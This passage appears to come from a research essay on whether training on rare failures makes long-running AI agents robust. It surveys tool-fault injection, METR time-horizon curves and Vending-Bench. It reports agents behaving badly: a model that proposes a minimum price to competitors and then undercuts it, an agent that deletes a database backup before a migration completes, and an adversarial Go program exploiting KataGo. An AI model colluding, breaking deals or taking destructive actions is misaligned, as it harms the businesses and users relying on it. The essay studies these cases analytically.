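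A worst-outcome objective can in principle respond to any kind of failure that lowers the score of some episodes, but it doesn't make failures occur. It gives extra weight to server failures when they happen, but does nothing about a collapse that no episode reaches, refunds that no score includes, or a customs law that the simulator has never applied.

### Injecting faults into the training of language-model agents

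Since 2025, researchers have increasingly applied these ideas to language-model agents by deliberately making the agents' tools fail. *PALADIN* (2025) inserted seven classes of tool failure into recorded attempts at tasks. A stronger model, GPT-5, then added steps to recover from each failure, and the agent trained on the repaired recordings.

Other work injects faults during training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), tool calls failed at random during training at rates from 0 to 10%. Mild failure rates did little harm to the agents' later performance with reliable tools, but high rates noticeably reduced it. The experiment did not test whether the faults made the agents more resilient.

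In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) injected tool failures, cut-off or misleading results, and users who were vague or changed their minds. Training started without these faults. Whenever the success rate with faults came within five percentage points of the rate without them, the researchers made the faults more frequent and more severe, but never included them in more than half of the attempts. On food-delivery tasks with faults, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 16% after training without faults and 13.25% after training with faults in every attempt. The gradual method also slightly improved success on tasks without faults.

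The training method compared attempts that contained faults only with each other. Otherwise, an agent that handled a broken tool well could look worse than one that made a mistake with working tools. Dong and colleagues instead compared all attempts at a task together, with faults in only a few of them. Their method scored higher overall on the same benchmark (29.1% against 25.9%), but the two methods differed in too many other ways for the scores to show which way of comparing attempts is better.

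None of this training applies a p/q weight to the faults, so the agents learn behavior suited to a world in which tools break often. That hardly matters for responses that take little effort, such as trying again, but it may have drawbacks elsewhere. In retail tasks without faults, the agent that Chen, Cai and colleagues had trained on faults wrote about twice as much text per attempt as one trained without them. The researchers suggest that the extra text makes its communication clearer, but generating it takes more compute even when nothing goes wrong.

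To make their faults realistic, Dong and colleagues recorded 177,700 tool results from existing benchmarks and sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families. During training they injected all eight about equally often, rather than at their natural rates, so that the agent got enough practice with the rare ones. The trained agent still did much worse with faulty tools, completing 38.4% of customer-service tasks compared with 62.1% when the tools worked.

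If a tool fault disappears by itself, an agent that just tries again looks resilient. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled which response to a fault could succeed. In some episodes trying again could work, in others the agent had to switch tools, and in the rest no tool could complete the task and the agent should have stopped and asked for help. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks under random tool faults, and success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations.

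They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on all three kinds of episode. On retail tasks it hadn't trained on, its success rate under faults rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. Giving the untrained model notes about alternative tools and past recoveries helped more, raising the rate to 36.9%. Training and notes together raised it to 40.8%. The faults in training were severe, with about two in five tool calls going wrong. The combined system still had an advantage of nine percentage points when only one in twenty calls went wrong. The reward gave no credit for stopping when a task was impossible, so the study doesn't show that the model learned to stop in those cases.

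The benefit carried over only weakly to other kinds of work. Without notes or further training, the retail agent improved by 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use, and these small gains may be partly due to chance. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *AgentRobustBench*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on misspelt requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but never on tools that failed while running. It still closed about 27% of the performance gap that such failures cause, compared with the same model trained on clean data. The researchers think it had learned to be more persistent. But each test contained only one error, on the first call, and the model could pass by trying again with the right tool.

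Nearly all of these faults are random shocks that occur and do their damage within one attempt. Some are harder to notice than others. In experiments by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, a tool sometimes returned a wrong fact with no error message. The notes lowered success in those cases from 33.8% to 29.2%, while adding training raised it to 39.8%. Learning to distrust plausible information could help an agent notice a slow build-up, but none of these experiments tested that. A tool that stays blocked for a whole episode resembles a lasting change in conditions on a small scale, except that the trainer has foreseen it and left another way to finish the task.

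### What Go programs did not learn from self-play

All these methods reproduce failures that a person or program has already found. Others can remain even after an enormous amount of training. For example, KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

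The attacking program won by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Such rings seldom arise in normal play, so KataGo had learned little about them from millions of practice games. The attack also worked against other strong programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

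An obvious remedy is to add the attack to the training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions that people had constructed from the known attack, alternating many rounds of training an attacker and training the defender against it, and using a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring, which the defenders had learned to handle in the training examples but not in general.

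However, a hostile opponent is a much harsher test than chance. If a blind spot comes up by chance in one game in a million, an ordinary player will almost never benefit from it, but an attacker can bring it about in nearly every game. The typical standing agent that Uesato and colleagues tested fell once in 110,000 random episodes, but about once in 33 when the search chose its starting conditions. An attacker's 97% win rate therefore doesn't mean that a long deployment will go wrong 97% of the time.

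For a shop, the reply is convincing about server failures, floods and late deliveries, which happen by chance. Practice with the hundred most common problems of this kind would prevent most of the losses they cause, even if some blind spots remained. The reply is much weaker for fraud, because a fraudster can easily try one trick after another and then repeat whichever works. A blind spot that would come up by chance once in a century may therefore cost the shop money every day.

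## How language-model agents fail in long runs

Companies use language-model agents on tasks that last hours, and researchers have had some run simulated businesses for a year. These agents probably trained mostly on much shorter tasks, so their failures are some evidence of how well short training prepares an agent for long use. Most of the collapses researchers have described began with an ordinary mistake, such as forgetting an order, rather than a rare event.

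### METR's latest measurements

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model METR evaluated in March 2026, has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours of skilled human work and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. The gap is typical, since 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

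In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

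The human task times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short, and a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

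### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task, just as the shop's server has the same chance of failing every day. This would happen if a task were a long series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

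S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If T is 16 hours, an agent that has got through the first 16 hours of a task has a 50% chance of getting through the next 16.

With a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon, where S(t) = 0.8, is 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5.2 hours, and the 99% horizon is 14 minutes. METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only 3.1 hours, so the model fails more often on tasks of a few hours than a constant hazard rate predicts. The discrepancy could be larger, because 16 hours is a lower limit for the model's 50% horizon. Human times that were all wrong by the same factor wouldn't explain it, since both horizons would change together.

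Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers and engineers use when the hazard rate changes over time:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

Here λ sets the overall level of the hazard rate. As the task goes on, the rate stays constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Better models had a lower λ, but their k was no lower. For people, k was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant rate he had assumed was probably wrong.

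For Claude Mythos Preview, horizons of 16 and 3.1 hours correspond to a k of about 0.69. METR itself uses a different curve, the log-logistic, which can also pass through both points. The curves disagree about very reliable performance and about very long tasks:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
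| Weibull, k = 0.69 | 3.1 hours | 2.1 minutes | 3% |
| Log-logistic | 3.1 hours | 4.2 minutes | 13% |

METR's data don't show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that each curve fitted a different seven models better. Ord notes that in these fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Hamilton estimates that comparing the curves at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

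All three 99% horizons in the table also fall in a range where task length is a poor guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A tiny change in the measured success rate could therefore move a 99% horizon from one end of this range to the other. These estimates are of very little use for predicting the chance of ruin for an agent that runs a shop for a year.

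### Why the failure rate seems to fall

Hamilton suggests that a falling hazard rate could mean agents overcome problems as they work. But METR's data come from separate tasks of different lengths, and a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if agents never became more reliable during a task.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and that an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour on hard tasks and 0.02 per hour on easy ones. At the start, the average failure rate is 0.26 per hour. After ten hours, the agent has failed at almost all the hard tasks, and more than 99% of the attempts still running are on easy ones. The average rate has therefore fallen to 0.024 per hour, even though the rate on each kind of task hasn't changed.

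Among a thousand shops, half of which make backups, the rate of closures from server failures would also fall over the years as the shops without backups disappeared. But a shop without backups that had survived for three years would still be in as much danger as on its first day.

Human performance could have the same explanation. Hamilton points out that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. This may be because those who lack the skill fail early, rather than because the others become more careful.

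In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. A discussion of *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing time horizons* suggests that success rates on individual tasks may cluster near 0% and 100%, because a task depends on subtasks that a model can either do or not do. An 80% horizon of three hours would then mean that the agent could reliably do four out of five three-hour tasks, and a user could identify those tasks and give it only those. An agent that failed at random on a fifth of its attempts at every task would have the same time horizon but be far less suitable for a long deployment. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would distinguish the two agents.

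### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's error rate can rise within a single run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

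If a model were right on 99% of turns and its errors were independent, it would have a 50% chance of getting through about 69 turns without a mistake. All but the two smallest models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

This decline might have happened because the growing text made the task harder, or because the models were imitating their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate these two explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100.

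Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on the first turn even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long text better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier errors lead to more errors because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

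Reasoning before answering stopped earlier mistakes from lowering a model's accuracy. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason first were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or deleting their previous reasoning may have reduced the influence of earlier turns. Removing the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

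Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even very large models couldn't add more than six when they had to answer without reasoning first.

However, the experiment doesn't show that reasoning models repair their mistakes, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A shop agent could pass a similar test by recording each new sale correctly in accounts that had been wrong for months. The researchers inspected the models' reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which would keep them from copying an error but also from finding it.

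### Where longer tasks break down

Real tasks also require an agent to plan, remember instructions and notice changes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made such tasks progressively longer to see where agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding required steps or by combining several tasks into one. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions didn't add to the length.

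The researchers collected more than 3,100 attempts, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. In each area, success declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a few extensions in website and robot tasks, and later in operating system and database tasks.

Part of this decline occurs because more subtasks give an agent more chances to fail. To find other causes, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. About 72.5% involved planning, instructions, the environment or a build-up of earlier errors. The other 27.5% involved limited memory, false assumptions, or ignoring an instruction that was still in the text. Planning and memory problems became more important as tasks grew longer. The categories leave some room for interpretation, as two experts reached an agreement score of only 0.61 on 40 failed attempts, where 0 is chance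 and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model and a human expert scored 0.84.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but they didn't test this directly. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four areas, and these models differ in much more than size. Larger models did much better on Sinha and colleagues' simpler task.

Some of their examples resemble the shop's rare failures. One agent deleted a database's backup before it had finished moving the data, so there was nothing to restore when the move failed. Another kept using old column names after someone had changed the database's structure. The researchers also describe an incident with OpenClaw, an email agent in real use, in which agents kept saving large attachments until the mail server stopped working. No single attachment did any harm, but the problem accumulated, much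 as the shop's surplus stock did. The examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

### A year of running a vending machine

The closest real experiment to the shop example is *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The model has to order stock, set prices and pay its bills. Each job is easy, but the run is very long. *The Agent Board* (2026), which compares tests of long-running agents, gives its length as more than 20 million tokens.

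Results varied widely between runs of the same model. The Decoder reports that the best models managed the business impressively in some runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically, the agent misunderstood its situation, for instance by believing an order had arrived when it hadn't. It then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the business, and rarely recovered. Models with room for more text failed in the same way, so running out of room doesn't seem to have been the cause.

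In these collapses, the agents lacked a reliable way to recover from a common mistake. The collapses don't show that the agents lacked exposure to rare failures, because late deliveries are routine for a shop and any training on similar tasks would probably include some. The same weakness would also leave the agents vulnerable to rare failures, which are usually harder to recover from.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later made it more realistic. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulated year with disruptions such as delays and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. The main score is a model's average over five runs. A chart from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows the best Western models' final balance rising by about $800 a month between 2025 and 2026, and the best Chinese models' by about $1,050. The chart includes only models that made a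 profit.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a version of Vending-Bench 2 in which three newer models competed for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the ordinary version of the benchmark, so models can still improve a lot.

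The higher averages suggest that collapse is no longer the usual outcome for the best models, but they aren't enough to establish that it is rare. A model that collapses in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a collapse. Even if all five runs succeed, the 95% confidence limit on the collapse rate is still 45%. One very profitable run can also keep the average high when another run fails.

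### Competing explanations

Long tasks differ from short ones in several ways, so agents could fail at them for reasons unrelated to rare events. For example, longer tasks may need more judgement. A person can write a single function to a clear specification in minutes, while a project that lasts weeks involves many choices with no obvious right answer. METR's November results support this, since models did worst where success was hardest to check. Difficulty in checking success is a problem with the reward, and a trainer couldn't solve it by making failures more common.

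An agent could also fail at a long task because it never learned a specialist technique that the task requires. Many of METR's longer tasks involve cryptography or machine learning, though current models know a great deal about both fields. Lack of knowledge can't explain the instability that Kim and colleagues saw in training when they made puzzles longer without changing their rules.

Ord's original explanation was that more steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake. This surely accounts for some failures, but most of these mistakes are common enough to appear in short training episodes. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred will make many in an hour of training. Lack of exposure during training is a plausible explanation only when the mistake is very rare or its consequences appear after the episode ends.

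This explanation is most plausible when an agent reaches a situation that was absent from its training. After working for days, an agent may have to deal with a huge record of its own actions, forgotten instructions or a nearly full mail server. If every training episode starts afresh and ends within an hour, the agent never meets these situations in training, as with the shop's surplus stock. Self-conditioning partly fits this explanation, since a long run leaves more errors for a model to imitate. But Sinha and colleagues produced it within 100 short turns, and models that had learned to reason avoided it, so very long episodes don't seem necessary to prevent it.

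Short training could also cause agents to manage time and resources poorly. Agents often misjudge how long a job will take, or persist with an approach that isn't working. An agent that trains under a one-hour limit can learn to divide up an hour, but it gets no practice in making a budget last for a year, where spending slightly too much each day adds up to a failure. But persisting with a bad approach lowers its reward even within an hour, so short training should be able to discourage that.

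Several of these causes can operate in the same run. In Vending-Bench, the first mistake was usually an ordinary slip, but the loops that followed may have come from self-conditioning or an unfamiliar situation. Lack of exposure therefore explains the failure to recover better than it explains the original mistake, though none of the experiments tested this.

### What these tests can't show

Developers mostly don't disclose how long their training episodes are, so it is unclear whether a model that collapsed after a simulated month had trained on episodes lasting minutes or weeks. Newer models are also larger and have better data, reasoning and tools, so they could have improved on Vending-Bench with or without longer training episodes.

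Test tasks may also differ from the work agents do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI to argue that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. In that data, the length of real research tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. However, staff may give agents messier work as the agents improve, which would complicate the comparison.

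Few of the tests include outside shocks. METR's horizons measure whether an agent can finish a task, and most of HORIZON's failures come from the agent's own decisions. Vending-Bench 2 includes disruptions, but its main score combines their effects with those of bad prices and forgotten orders. An agent could earn a high average through good pricing even if it relied on a single supplier.

Testing for rare failures by waiting for them would take a lot of tokens. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has less than a 1% chance of ruin in a year, a tester would need about 300 simulated years without a collapse. At 20 million tokens per simulated year, that is 6 billion tokens for one model. A test that uses fewer tokens would make two copies of a running business halfway through the year and cut off the main supplier in only one. Comparing the two would show how well the agent coped with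 that shock, but not how it would cope with one the tester hadn't thought of.
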